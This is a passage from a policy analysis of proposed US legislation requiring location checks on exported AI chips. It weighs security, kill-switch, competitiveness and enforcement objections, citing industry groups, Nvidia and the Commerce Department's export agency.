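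The June text gives the industry much of the review it asked for. Commerce would have to consult companies and hardware-security experts, analyse the costs, and recommend technically feasible methods. The rule could demand only techniques feasible on the day the Act became law. A company that couldn't make pings work could still send an auditor, which requires no new technology.

The objection that the features are "untested" is fair where owners are trying to cheat, but "infeasible" is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's compulsory tool for foreign neoclouds, or with what Foster says the company told him privately. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) reports that Nvidia now says it is working with Congress and the administration.

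### New security holes

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposed the original bill because a tracking feature could give attackers a way in. The same chips run in American government and military systems, so a flaw in the feature could reveal where those systems are or let someone disable them. Old chips would keep the flaw for years. Tech Policy Press made a similar point about chips that "call home".

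The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while leaving the government a way to decrypt them. The next year a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in the access system. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The comparison to Clipper is a weaker objection than it sounds. Clipper was designed to let an outsider read the user's data, while a location ping only requires a signature from the chip, which recent Nvidia chips can already give. A smuggler who stole the chip's key could fake its location, but the key alone would not let him read the customer's files or stop the chip.

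Some risk remains in the software that carries messages between the accelerator and a server outside the building, since any program that accepts connections from the internet can have bugs. Offline sites could avoid that risk by using audits. The optional register may be the more tempting target, since one break-in could reveal the location and user of every exported accelerator. BIS would need to protect it at least as carefully as it protects licence applications.

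### Back doors and kill switches

Foreign buyers fear that an American law on chip security will give Washington control over their computers. The original bill gave them some reason to, since the Senate version called for officials to examine "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, as the Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out. That could mean slowing the chips or switching them off. RAND and CNAS had already proposed broadly similar licensing schemes.

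Beijing's questions about the H20 followed in July 2025, and Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors or kill switches. Transformer observes that timed pings need neither, and a chip goes on computing whether or not it answers one. Nvidia was therefore arguing against remote disabling, and its statement did not rule out pings.

The June text does not require kill switches, which addresses most of the fear. Some suspicion remains because the later assessment has to consider methods of preventing "unauthorized use", and a future Commerce Secretary might read that broadly. Congress could settle the matter by banning remote disabling under this law. Nvidia could help by letting outside experts inspect the firmware that answers the pings, as it already does with the source code of its Fleet Intelligence agent.

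None of this is likely to satisfy Beijing. When senators prepared to add the three bills to the defence package, the Chinese embassy warned of damage to global supply chains and called on Washington to stop "politicising" trade (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's objection is a poor guide to what a buyer in Brazil would accept, because the checks are meant to keep chips out of China.

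### Lost sales

Buyers who distrust tracked chips could turn to Huawei. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy adds that security mechanisms could need extra components and power, making American chips slower as well as less trusted. That was a fair concern about a bill that might have required new hardware, but it doesn't apply to a software ping, which would interrupt a chip for a fraction of a second a few times a day.

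How many buyers would leave depends on the alternatives. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, but SemiAnalysis's calculation of SMIC's capacity suggests that Huawei could now have many more. China's own companies will want most of them, so foreign buyers may still struggle to get Chinese chips in bulk. Even so, the threat of switching is more credible than it was in 2025.

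Without a location check, buyers in the five newly restricted countries may be refused a licence, so a Malaysian cloud company might prefer a chip that answers location pings to no chip at all. Buyers in Germany or India don't face that choice, and some of them will dislike location checks on principle.

The Act would let Commerce waive the requirements if it found that they put an undue burden on American competitiveness, that they were inconsistent with national security, and that its other export powers couldn't deal with the foreign competition. Commerce would compare American and foreign chips every year, and would have to give Congress 30 days' notice of any waiver, with detailed figures. These strict conditions should keep waivers from becoming routine.

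### Who reads the reports

Tech Policy Press argues that the costs would fall on honest companies while smugglers kept smuggling. It prefers better customer vetting, closer supervision of resellers and more monitoring of cloud companies. Those would help, and the November rule moves in that direction, but they complement a location check rather than replace it. Vetting failed in most of the prosecuted cases because the buyer lied, and a check after delivery doesn't depend on the buyer telling the truth.

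BIS's limited capacity is a more serious problem. Transformer describes the agency's resources as extremely constrained, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, has said that the smuggling it catches may be "just the tip of the iceberg". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that companies, not the government, would have to prove where their chips are, leaving BIS free to concentrate on smugglers.

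Companies can do the counting, but only the government can seize a shipment or bring a case. Even if only 500 chips were still not responding after the repair period, they might be spread over dozens of buyers in several countries. Visiting the sites would require agents abroad and permission from the host governments.

The Act would also require Commerce to produce an assessment, a report to Congress, a proposed rule, a final rule, and then yearly reviews of the mechanisms and of foreign competition. The June text provides no money for this work. Meanwhile, BIS has to process licence applications from five more countries and from the data centres that must be licensed by February. If Congress passes the mandate without the larger budget that the White House has requested, officials may have to take people off investigations to write the rules.
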